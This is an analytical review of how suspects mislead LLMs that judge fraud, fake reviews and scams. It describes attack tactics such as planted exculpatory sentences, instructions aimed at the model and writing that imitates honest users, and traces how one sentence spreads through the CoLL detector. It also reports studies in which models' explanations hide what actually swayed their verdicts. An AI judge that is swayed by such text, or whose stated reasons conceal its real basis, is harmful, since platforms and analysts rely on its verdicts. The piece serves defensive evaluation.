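# Misleading text and language models that judge suspicious accounts and items

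## Asking a language model whether something is suspicious

Online platforms, banks and security teams have to decide which accounts, reviews, messages and web pages are fraudulent, and there are too many for people to read. Some now hand part of the work to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that answers written prompts. An LLM can read an unfamiliar profile and explain in plain words what looks wrong. But the person under suspicion often wrote the text that the model reads, and can try to mislead the model by imitating ordinary users, rewording a message until it passes, asserting innocence, giving the model orders, or burying the evidence in harmless text.

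Take an invented case. A shopping site wants to know whether a reviewer called tidyhome_84 is a genuine customer, and sends an LLM this record:

| Field | Content | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | A parent of two who promises honest reviews | The account holder |
| Ten reviews | All five stars, over three weeks; six praise products from one seller | The account holder |
| Account age | 24 days | The site's clock |
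| Purchases | Four of the ten products, bought through the site | The site's payment records |
| Links | Four other reviewers praised the same six products in the same week; two of them share a device with tidyhome_84 | The site's logs and other people's behaviour |

The site puts its own instructions before the record. They tell the model to look for signs of paid reviewing, then answer with a verdict, a score from 0 to 100 and reasons. The model returns "suspicious, 78" and adds that the account is three weeks old and has praised one seller six times, in step with four other accounts. The model receives the instructions, the site's logs and the suspect's own sentences as a single text, and nothing in that format makes the logs count for more than the profile.

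*JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese retailer JD.com uses to judge whether reviews are suspicious. The system gives a language model the review, a description of any photo, similar reviews from the past 30 days, and the users, devices, internet addresses and products that connect them. JD.com prompts the model to assess whether the shared devices and accounts suggest collusion and whether the reviews are unnaturally similar. The model returns a chain of evidence, a risk score and a judgment. JD.com acts on high-risk cases automatically and sends medium-risk cases to people, along with the model's evidence.

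### What job the model has

*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) sorts LLMs in fraud and moderation work into seven roles, from classifier to investigating agent. For studying misleading text, distinguishing three jobs is enough, because the effects of a mistake spread differently in each.

The simplest approach is to have the LLM give the verdict. In *SCAMNET*, Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues (2025) trained an LLM to judge shopping websites. It reads the web address, the page text, the outgoing links and the domain's public registration record, then classifies the site as legitimate or a scam. A second round of training taught it to add reasons, which an analyst can check before blocking the site. If the page text misleads the model into classifying a scam as legitimate and nobody checks, the site stays up.

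An LLM can also act as an evidence generator, writing reasons for or against suspicion that another model or a person uses to decide. The JD.com system does this in its medium-risk cases. In *Court of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a courtroom-style version in which several LLMs argue and another model produces the score. A misled evidence generator writes a fluent argument for the wrong side, and the damage depends on how much the model or person making the decision relies on it.

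An LLM can also turn text into numbers. *CAMERA* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) passes each user's text through an LLM and keeps only the long list of numbers the LLM computes. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A separate model then searches for accounts with unusual numbers. If tidyhome_84 writes like a satisfied customer, its numbers will be similar to those of satisfied customers. The LLM gives no written reason that a human reviewer could dispute, so this is probably the hardest of the jobs to audit.

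### Who writes which field

How much a suspect can do depends on what is in the right-hand column of the table. *What Does the Bot Say?* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) divides a social media account into metadata, posts and network. It treats follower counts and creation dates as hard to manipulate with an LLM's help, and posts and the list of followed accounts as easy to alter.

The same division applies to tidyhome_84. Its owner can rewrite the profile and all ten reviews in a minute. The owner can't make the account older, although a fraudster can buy an old one. Purchases cost money. How hard a link is to fake depends on its direction. Anyone can follow a stranger, but getting established customers to follow back takes either their cooperation or many fake accounts. "Hard to fake" therefore means expensive to fake, and a fraudster with enough money at stake will pay to fake some of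 these signals.

Website owners have even more room to mislead a detector. They choose three of the shopping-site detector's four inputs: the address, the page text and the outgoing links. They also choose any page code that a detector might read. The fourth input, the registration record, comes partly from outside because the registry sets the date. In the JD.com experiments, Lu and colleagues found that removing users, devices and other connecting entities from the evidence reduced performance more than removing the related reviews, which suggests that outside fields are valuable.

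### Graphs and scores

Researchers usually store links between accounts as a text-attributed graph, a network in which each node carries text and each link records a relation. Xu and colleagues write it as G = (V, E, T, A), where V is the nodes, E the links, T the texts, and A a grid with a 1 wherever a link joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else. Together, tidyhome_84 and its four fellow reviewers make a graph with five nodes and five texts. Links join tidyhome_84 to each of the other four, so its row in the grid holds four 1s and a 0 for itself.

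A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that scores a node from its own features and those of the nodes linked to it. Suppose tidyhome_84 has a suspicion score of 0.2 based on text alone, and the other four reviewers have scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, an average of 0.8. A GNN that gave equal weight to the account's own score and its neighbours' average would raise tidyhome_84 to 0.5. Real GNNs learn the weights from data, use long lists of numbers instead of a single score, and repeat the step to include information from neighbours of neighbours. An LLM has trouble doing this alone because the text soon becomes too long for a prompt as more neighbours are included.

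The detector gives each account a score, and the site flags every account above some threshold. The catch rate, which many papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the detector flags. If the site flags 80 of 100 fraudulent accounts, the catch rate is 80%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of legitimate cases that the detector flags. If the site flags 30 of 1,000 legitimate accounts, the false alarm rate is 3%. The rarer fraud is, the more serious a 3% false alarm rate becomes.

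A detection rate and a false alarm rate are only informative together. Bitaab and colleagues asked language models to judge whether shopping sites were fraudulent. Given two worked examples, the older model GPT-3.5 caught 100% of the fraudulent sites but also flagged 97.62% of the legitimate ones. GPT-4 without examples caught 91.26%, with a false alarm rate of 11.23%. With two examples, it caught only 68.90%, but its false alarm rate fell to 1.50%. Which GPT-4 setup is better depends on how the flags are used.

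AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case scores as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose two fraudulent accounts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three genuine ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The fraudulent account scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one fraudulent and one genuine account, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

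The attack success rate is the share of attacked bad cases that the detector fails to flag, but studies differ in which cases they include. In the earlier example, the site caught 80 of 100 fraudulent accounts. After the owners reword their reviews, it catches only 50, all of which it had caught before. Counted over all 100 accounts, the attack success rate is 50%, but that includes 20 accounts the site was already missing. A study that attacks only the 80 accounts the site used to catch would report 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, for the same attack.

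### Misled, or short of information

A model that judges fraud has a different role from a model that a fraudster wants to cheat. Suppose an LLM shopping assistant reads the reviews by tidyhome_84 and recommends the seller's frying pan. The assistant is the fraudster's target, much as a human shopper would be, and nobody asked it whether the reviews were honest. Gabani makes a similar distinction between research on the safety of LLMs and research on LLMs as tools for safety work. A test of a shopping assistant counts bad recommendations, while a test of a fraud judge counts fraudsters who pass, so a high rate in one is little evidence of a high rate in the other, even if the same sentence caused both kinds of error.

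Some of the models' mistakes happen because the text misled them, and others because the input never contained the answer. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested seven LLMs on 50 product reviews, 25 from real Amazon customers and 25 that ChatGPT-o1 had written to look human. None of the seven got more than 50% right, and together they caught about 9% of the fakes. Grok-3 called every review real, which gave it 50% accuracy without catching a single fake, a good reason not to rely on accuracy alone. The 288 people who took the same test averaged 50.8%.

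The models probably failed mostly because a few dozen words about a kitchen product don't contain enough evidence for anyone to tell whether a review is real. But they also relied on length, a bad cue, and tended to accept longer reviews as real, which helped them on the genuine reviews and hurt them on the fakes. Both kinds of failure can contribute to the same result, although 50 reviews is a small sample for estimating how much each contributed here.

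Experts, too, sometimes lack the information they need to judge an item. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, labelled 2,742 messages and posts as scam, clean or uncertain. The 802 items (29%) labelled "uncertain" were those that expert annotators could not settle without outside details such as the sender's address. A model that misjudges one of these items may lack the same details, and was not necessarily misled by the text.

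Extra records can correct this kind of mistake. Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, had an LLM look up confirmed scams and company policies before scoring a message, and the false alarm rate fell from 17.2% to 3.5%. Showing that text misled a model requires a different experiment, one that changes only the words the suspect controls, keeps the facts of the case fixed, and checks whether the verdict changes. For tidyhome_84, the experiment would keep the same 24 days, purchases and shared device but use a new profile and ten new reviews.

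### Results when nobody attacks the model

Before measuring an attack, one needs to know how often these models fail without one. Most published work on fraud tests models only without attacks; Gabani found that most of the 18 fraud and investigation sources in the survey did not include adversarial testing. Two studies from 2026 give the most useful figures. Both use scam messages written to fool people, apparently without an LLM judge in mind.

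In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu, Butler and colleagues (2026) collected 175,430 scam exchanges from screenshots that Reddit users had posted between June 2020 and December 2025. For harmless text they used Topical Chat, a collection of more than 230,000 human conversations. They simply asked four models whether the text was a scam. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. LLaMA 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, while the newer LLaMA 4 Scout missed more than twice as many. Mistral Fraud, a model trained on synthetic fraud transcripts, flagged 60.2% of the harmless conversations, which makes it useless as a filter. GPT-5's provider also refused to process 6,149 of the scam messages because of inappropriate content, so a platform would need a rule for messages that get no answer.

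The 0.5% is probably too low for everyday use, because friendly conversation about set topics looks nothing like a scam. The messages that cause false alarms are genuine notices from banks, couriers and employers. Topcuoglu's team used a harder mix, which included legitimate messages that paid volunteers submitted as screenshots, and got far worse results. The table shows six of their nine models with the plain prompt.

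| Model | Scams caught | Clean items recognised | Uncertain items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o1 | 92.4% | 58.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.9% | 42.6% | 25.9% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 87.8% | 32.9% | 42.3% |
| ChatGPT 4 Turbo | 82.9% | 11.0% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.5% | 11.5% | 57.0% |

Llama 3 8B has the highest catch rate in the table but is close to worthless, because it calls nearly everything a scam. The best model overall, which Topcuoglu and colleagues call ChatGPT 4o1, labelled 64% of the items correctly. It missed only 7.6% of the scams, but about a third of the items it called scams, roughly 620, weren't labelled as scams. At least 350 of those must have been items that experts couldn't settle, so much of its false alarm problem comes from giving a firm answer where the text doesn't support one. A security company ran Llama 3.1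 70B on 59,991 of its own samples and got 60% right, against 61% on the public set, so the small size of the public set doesn't explain the poor scores.

Measured accuracy depends at least as much on the test as on the model. ChatGPT 4o labelled 62% of these items correctly, but *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) reports 97% accuracy for GPT-4o at detecting scam scenarios. The studies agree that some scams are easy to detect, such as parcel-delivery scams, which reuse the same few scripts. ChatGPT 4o1 caught 120 of 121 of them. Lu, Butler and colleagues found that "wrong number" messages were the most often misclassified across all four of their models. These messages open with an innocent-looking greeting and bring up money only later, so the early text may contain no evidence of fraud.

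All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes. The error rates are most useful as a reminder to compare attack results with the model's mistakes on unaltered text. If GPT-5 passes 18.8% of scam messages as originally written, and an experiment that rewords the same messages reports an attack success rate of 25%, the rewording added only about six percentage points. The prompt also has to stay fixed. When Topcuoglu's team asked Mistral 7B to argue both sides before answering, its catch rate on the same text fell from 58.5% to 10.3% because it now called almost everything uncertain.

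## Evidence written by a model and how its errors spread

A simple way to get evidence from an LLM is to ask one model to argue both sides, as Topcuoglu's team did. In more elaborate systems, some LLMs write evidence and another checks it. CoLL, Xu and colleagues' courtroom-style system, is a good one to examine in detail because they published its prompts and the formula for every step.

### From text to score in CoLL

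CoLL looks for anomalies, meaning nodes in a text-attributed graph that don't fit in with the rest. It first has LLMs write about each node. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, plays two "prosecutors". The contextual prosecutor reads only the node's text and answers "normal" or "abnormal", with an explanation. The structural prosecutor reads the node's text next to a neighbour's and answers "related" or "unrelated". Each gives five opinions. The judge, a larger model (Llama 3.1 70B), reads the node's text, the neighbours' texts and all ten opinions, then writes a short explanation and a verdict.

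CoLL then turns this writing into numbers. A text encoder converts the node's original text into a list called x_orig and the judge's output into a list called x_verd. A gate, which is a set of trained weights, controls how much of each list to keep:

```
f = σ(W_f x_orig + U_f x_verd + b_f)
i = σ(W_i x_orig + U_i x_verd + b_i)
o = σ(W_o x_orig + U_o x_verd + b_o)

h = LN(o · (f · x_orig + i · x_verd))
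```

Each W and U is a grid of weights and each b is a list of constants, all set during training. The function σ converts every number to a value between 0 and 1, so f is the share of the original text to keep, i is the share of the verdict to include, and o is the share of the mixture to pass on. The dots mean that the lists are multiplied position by position. LN, layer normalisation, rescales the result to a standard average and spread, and h is the node's final list.

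Suppose one position in the lists for tidyhome_84 holds 0.2 for the original text and 0.9 for the verdict. With f = 0.5 and i = 0.8, the mixture is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, of which 0.72 comes from the verdict.

A GNN combines the lists of linked nodes, and CoLL averages the results for a node's neighbours into a summary, e. It then computes a match score, s = σ(e W h), where W is one more trained grid. Training pushes this score up when a node meets its own neighbourhood (s⁺) and down when it meets some other node's neighbourhood (s⁻). It uses no examples labelled as anomalies. The final anomaly score for a node v is

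```
score(v) = (1/R) × Σ (s⁻ − s⁺)
```

where Σ adds up R rounds of sampling, 256 in the experiments. An ordinary node might have s⁺ = 0.9 and s⁻ = 0.2, which gives −0.7. An odd node matches its own neighbourhood hardly better than a stranger's, say 0.4 against 0.3, and gets −0.1. Higher means more suspicious.

The word "abnormal" in a verdict raises the score only if it makes the node a worse match for its neighbours. If the judge called tidyhome_84 and its four fellow reviewers all abnormal, their lists might match each other well, and the score could stay low. The experiments included no ring of accounts with similar text, so they don't show how often this would happen.

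### What the tests measured

Xu and colleagues compared CoLL with 11 other detectors on four datasets, reporting average precision as well as AUROC. Average precision is the mean, over all true anomalies, of the share of anomalies among the nodes ranked down to and including that one. Guessing would give about 4% here, because 4% of the nodes are anomalies.

| Dataset | Nodes | AUROC, CoLL | AUROC, best rival | Average precision, CoLL | Average precision, best rival |
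|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 27.4% | 21.2% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 81.9% | 78.8% | 37.0% | 19.4% |
| History | 41,551 | 79.3% | 79.1% | 39.7% | 27.2% |
| ogbn-Arxiv | 169,343 | 87.2% | 81.2% | 45.0% | 27.7% |

On Cora and History, AUROC is practically tied. The gain in average precision is much larger, so CoLL puts more true anomalies near the top of the list, where an analyst would start.

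The ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time, suggest that each part helps. Two specialised prosecutors beat one that looked for both kinds of anomaly, and adding the judge improved the results again. The gate beat a plain average of the text and the verdict, as well as either one alone. The verdict therefore carries useful information on these datasets, but errors from anything that misleads the judge also reach the gate through the verdict.

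CoLL is also cheap. Xu and colleagues estimate that running the LLMs over ogbn-Arxiv takes about 7.1 hours and costs about $86, or a twentieth of a cent per node. The estimate appears to include only one opinion from each prosecutor, although the judge's prompt refers to five. With five from each, the total would be roughly $105 and 22 hours.

The harder question is what these anomalies have to do with fraud. Cora, Pubmed and ogbn-Arxiv are networks of scientific papers linked by citations, and History is a network of books on Amazon that customers buy or view together. None came with labelled anomalies, so Xu and colleagues made them, in four equal groups:

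- For the first group, they sampled 50 other nodes, took the one whose text was least similar, and inserted a passage from it at a random point.
- For the second, they chose a source in the same way but replaced some of the node's sentences with sentences from it.
- For the third, they picked nodes at random and linked them all to each other.
- For the fourth, they gave a node extra links to random other nodes.

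The prompts closely fit these anomalies. The contextual prosecutor is instructed to look for content that is irrelevant or off the main topic, and to ignore spelling and grammar. The structural prosecutor must judge whether one paper should cite another, or whether two history books are related. None of the prompts is about whether someone is lying. All of tidyhome_84's reviews stay on topic, and its neighbours praise the same six products, so the correct answers would be "normal" and "related". To catch paid reviewers, a site would need to write new prompts, and the scores in the table are weak evidence of how those would perform.

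Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Text-Attributed Graph Anomaly Detection via Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, criticise anomalies made by altering existing text because the results are often unnatural or incoherent. Their benchmark adds anomalies in which an LLM rewrites a node's text fluently but on the wrong topic. LLMs did better on anomalies in the text, and GNNs on anomalies in the links, which supports the division of labour in CoLL. But the rewritten texts still don't resemble what a fraudster writes, because someone paid to review a frying pan will write about the frying pan.

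### One misleading sentence, step by step

Suppose a site gives CoLL new prompts about paid reviewing, and the owner of tidyhome_84 adds a sentence to the profile that explains away the six reviews for one seller. The sentence enters at these points:

| Step | How the sentence gets in |
|---|---|
| Contextual prosecutor | Directly, for each of five opinions |
| Structural prosecutor | Directly, next to a neighbour's text, for each of five opinions |
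| Judge | Directly, once; indirectly, wherever the ten opinions repeat it or rely on it |
| Text encoder, original text | Directly, once |
| Text encoder, verdict | Indirectly, through the judge's explanation |
| Gate and GNN | Indirectly, through both lists of numbers |

That makes 12 direct readings of one sentence. The sentence can also affect how CoLL judges the other four reviewers, because the structural prosecutor may read tidyhome_84's profile as a neighbour's text and the GNN includes tidyhome_84 in the neighbourhood summary. If one person runs all five accounts, that person can write five profiles that support each other.

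The sentence can't change the links, which come from the site's logs. In the published design, though, the links are the only outside evidence. The LLMs receive no account age, purchase record or device data.

A prosecutor that accepts the sentence might write that the profile explains the review pattern. The judge then sees the same claim twice, first in the node's own text and then as a prosecutor's finding. In three of the four datasets, the judge's prompt warns that the prosecutors' opinions vary in reliability. None of the prompts includes a similar warning about the node's text.

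The judge sometimes overrules the prosecutors correctly. For one History book with a foreign passage, four of the five contextual opinions were "normal", and the judge sided with the fifth. For another, several opinions flagged a typo and subjective phrasing in an ordinary description, and the judge correctly rejected them. Xu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't report how often the judge overruled a correct opinion. The foreign passage also wasn't written to persuade the judge.

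### When several models make the same mistake

A second opinion helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose three judges each get 30% of cases wrong and decide by majority. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 18.9% of cases, and all three in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%, so the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, no better than a single judge. If exactly two judges were wrong whenever any erred, the majority would do worse than a single judge, because the 90 errors the three make in 100 cases would produce 45 wrong decisions.

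Real judges probably fall between independent and identical. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives an example of three judges from the same model family that each err 15% of the time. With an assumed error correlation of 0.6, the majority errs 11.4% of the time, compared with about 6% if the judges were independent. The same method gives 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 21.6% = 26.6% for the 30% judges. These figures don't carry over exactly to CoLL, because its judge weighs arguments instead of counting votes, but that judge still can't correct a mistake it also makes.

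Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine LLMs from seven model families. The main test asked what relationship one sentence had to another (implied, contradicted or neither) for 1,000 pairs that 100 people each had labelled. Kohli converted the overlap into a number of effective votes:

```
n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) φ)
```

A panel of k judges is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes, and three would be equivalent to 1.7. The nine-judge panel got 72.0% of the pairs right, and its best member got 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

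Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the overlap in their errors, lowering the count to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Kohli's three most similar pairs of models all crossed company lines, with Claude and Gemini the closest. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same developer were more alike, but so were more accurate models in general. They also found that an LLM used to grade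 other models overrates weaker ones, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. CoLL uses a similar arrangement, with a large Llama model grading the work of a small one.

Other tasks show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for people's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with a different kind of commercial judging model and found that the LLMs also made nearly all of the errors that this model made confidently.

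In a counterexample, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four LLM judges decided whether AI agents had handled airline and retail conversations successfully. Combining the judges helped because their biases pointed in opposite directions and partly cancelled. The size of the benefit depended on the rule for ties, which occurred in 27% of conversations. In the retail comparison between two agents, treating ties as failures left an error of 0.5 percentage points, while treating them as successes exaggerated the gap by 8.3 points.

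None of these studies measured fraud detection, and all of them looked at mistakes that nobody had tried to cause. An attack may well make the models' errors overlap more. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) attributes shared errors to common training data, similar alignment training and anchors in the prompt, and a suspect can supply such an anchor. If three judges err independently on 10% of ordinary cases, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If one sentence from a suspect misleads all three together in 20% of cases, the majority is wrong in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.028 = 22.2% of them, and testing the judges on ordinary cases would not reveal this increase.

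Errors can also spread through opinions that one model passes to another. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) found that panels can make errors when their members receive false opinions attributed to other members. In CoLL, a misled prosecutor can write a false opinion itself, without anyone forging it.

### Whether a written reason shows why the model decided

Xu and colleagues present CoLL's readable explanations as an advantage over detectors that output only a number. But the judge's explanation accompanies its own verdict, and the gate and the GNN produce the final score afterward. The verdict and the score can conflict, so an analyst might open a case near the top of the list and find an explanation of why it is normal. The prompt also has the contextual prosecutor give its one-word answer before its explanation. LLMs generate text in order, so that explanation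 can't have contributed to the answer.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what influenced the model's answer. A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the case. If a model acting as prosecutor writes that the suspect's profile accounts for the six reviews, and the profile did influence its answer, the explanation is faithful but the model was misled. An analyst can at least see that the verdict relies on the suspect's own claim. It is worse if the profile changed the verdict but the explanation cites something else, because the analyst can't see that reliance.

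*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLMs on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, changing one attribute at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one version of a loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Neither explanation mentioned religion. The model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Over 2,500 applications, it approved minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, and when the decision flipped, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time. These effects are small, but nobody had optimised the details that caused them to sway the model.

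Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested five small models, including the Llama 3.1 8B that CoLL uses for its prosecutors. The models compared two summaries that had the same content but were labelled as written by different kinds of system. Even when the label didn't change Llama's verdict, about 25 to 35% of its explanations leaned towards the label. For three of the other models, the figure was 10% or less. Rewriting one summary in a more confident tone shifted 4 to 11% of verdicts towards it, and 8 to 14% when the models first had to reason through set criteria. The labels' effect on verdicts was inconsistent, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

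Newer models often write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. How well it records what influenced the answer depends on where the influence comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open models hints about a user's views and checked whether their reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views. All 15 recorded it less often when the hint arrived as data from a tool than when the same words were in the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material such as emails. Both findings are discouraging for fraud detection, because a suspect's profile usually reaches a fraud model as retrieved data and often hints at innocence without claiming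 it. However, the findings may not fully carry over, since adapting to a user's politics is different from believing a stranger's excuse.

Evidence on whether models' written reasoning shows what they relied on is mixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models disclosed relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) studied eleven models and found that those not told to hide anything tended to write out how they used a hint, even when they could have used it without mentioning it.

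The best case for written reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked whether an explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do in a similar case. Five other models made the predictions, with and without the explanation, for 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

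```
gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If an explanation raises the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 84%, it adds 4 of the 20 missing points, which counts as a gain of 20%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, so the models seem to have some knowledge of their own criteria. But 5 to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for instance, let a car hit four men and spare four women, citing a principle of not intervening, but it intervened when the sexes were swapped.

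In fraud work, an explanation that matches a model's verdict doesn't show that the verdict is right. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal, 2025) measured whether the words in an email that drove a model's verdict also drove its explanation, with 1 as a perfect match. On phishing emails, Llama 2 7B scored 0.97 but caught only 40% of them, while WizardLM 2 7B scored 0.12 and caught 80%. The test used only 20 phishing emails and old models, so it proves little about rates, but it does show that a model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

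A more direct check is to delete the suspicious sentence and rerun the prosecutors and the judge, the same kind of test that shows whether text misled a model. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies this idea to explanations by comparing the concepts that most affect a model's answers with the concepts its explanations mention. One rerun isn't enough because the same model can give different answers and explanations for identical input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. If the verdict changes in most of ten reruns without the sentence and in almost none of ten with it, the sentence mattered, even if the explanation doesn't cite it.

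## Fraudsters who write like ordinary users

A fraudster who expects a model to look for odd or promotional writing can write the way honest customers do. Pan and colleagues, who built the CAMERA detector, call this semantic camouflage. They describe fraudsters who manipulate a product's reputation with reviews phrased as ordinary criticism. Such a review resembles the ones around it, without claiming to be legitimate or giving the model instructions.

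Fraudsters also use an older tactic, hiding behind links to honest accounts. Dou and colleagues designed a GNN to resist camouflaged fraudsters in 2020, and *A Label-Free Heterophily-Guided Approach for Unsupervised Graph Fraud Detection* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still reports that fraudsters tend to build extra connections to honest users. In the earlier example, four suspicious neighbours raised tidyhome_84's score from 0.2 to 0.5. Suppose its owner also reviews some popular products, which links the account to 12 honest customers, each with a score of 0.1. The neighbours' average falls from 0.8 to 0.275, and the account's combined score falls to about 0.24.

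Many detectors counter this by cutting links between accounts that look different. That would cut tidyhome_84's links to the 12 honest customers if their reviews read differently from its own. But if tidyhome_84 writes like them, the links look normal and the detector keeps them, so imitating honest users' writing also protects the older tactic of linking to them.

### Two hard cases

Nobody can apply the definition from the text alone, because it depends on who is writing and why. Suppose a rival seller pays a reviewer to give a frying pan three stars and complain that the handle gets hot. The complaint is plausible, and other customers may have made it too. Meng and colleagues cite a British government study that defines a fake review as one that doesn't reflect a genuine experience and aims to mislead. If the reviewer never used the pan, the review is fake by the study's definition, and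 borrowing a typical customer's complaint is semantic camouflage.

But suppose the paid reviewer did buy the pan and burn a hand on it. Hiding the payment is still deceptive, but the reviewer hasn't imitated anyone. The invented complaint, the paid but true one and an unpaid customer's complaint could all use exactly the same words.

An honest customer may write only that a pan is great and arrived on time. A detector that flags this review raises a false alarm, because there is no fraud to camouflage. Many honest reviews are this brief. In a sample of 1,000 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, Meng and colleagues found an average length of 30 words, and a tenth of the reviews had fewer than four words.

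Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista (2026), in *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection*, instruct Llama 3.1 8B to label generic, templated or promotional text as fake, and imperfect text grounded in experience as real. Used alone, this rule would label the paid complaint about the handle as real and the honest customer's review as fake. They soften the rule by telling the model not to treat praise, length, detail or emotion as signs of a fake, and by giving it similar reviews for comparison.

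### The claim that imitation misleads the evidence

Pan and colleagues argue that when fraudsters imitate ordinary users, LLMs are "easily misled" and write incorrect evidence. Their target is CoLL, the courtroom-style system. For imitation to explain why CoLL does badly, four things have to be true:

- The fraudsters in the data imitate ordinary users.
- The LLM's evidence depends on cues in the text.
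- When those cues are missing, the LLM writes wrong evidence.
- The wrong evidence makes the detector worse than it would be without any.

CoLL's LLMs read only the texts of a node and its neighbours, so its evidence depends on text by design. Not every detector that uses an LLM works this way. In *Can LLMs Find Fraudsters?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4 describe fraudulent and honest reviews in general terms, then feed numbers computed from those descriptions to a GNN. Because GPT-4 never reads a suspect's text, a fraudster can't mislead it by writing like an ordinary user.

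Pan and colleagues compared CAMERA with CoLL and eight other detectors on four datasets. None of the detectors had labelled examples to learn from, and all used the same OpenAI model to turn text into numbers. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over five runs. A dash means the detector ran out of memory.

| Detector | Reddit | Instagram | AmazonVideo | YelpChi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMERA | 65.1 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 61.7 |
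| CoLL | 59.3 | 44.0 | 50.3 | 47.3 |
| CoLA | 58.6 | 45.1 | 51.1 | 48.6 |
| TAGAD | 56.7 | 44.8 | 51.6 | 42.2 |
| CMUCL | 60.7 | 44.4 | 54.0 | – |
| HUGE | 60.6 | 44.1 | 51.8 | – |
| PREM | 54.9 | 54.4 | 58.1 | – |
| TAM | 63.1 | 47.5 | – | – |
| ADA-GAD | 64.1 | 45.0 | – | – |
| DOMINANT | 62.9 | 45.4 | – | – |

CoLL scores 6 points lower than CAMERA on Reddit and 13 to 14 points lower on the other three datasets. The gap is large, but CAMERA differs from CoLL in almost every part, so the gap alone doesn't show that the LLM's evidence caused it.

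CoLA is a better comparison because it also scores a node by how badly it matches its neighbours, but without LLM-written evidence. CoLL scores 0.6 points higher than CoLA on Reddit and 0.8 to 1.4 points lower on the others. In tests by Xu and colleagues, who built CoLL, CoLL beat CoLA by 0.6 to 6.1 points. The evidence that helped on scientific papers and books seems to add almost nothing here. If that evidence were seriously wrong, CoLL should have scored well below CoLA.

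The Instagram results fit the claim even less well. Eight of the detectors compared with CAMERA on Instagram use no LLM-written evidence that imitation could corrupt, yet seven of those eight scored between 44.1% and 47.5%. CoLL probably did poorly on Instagram for the same reason they did.

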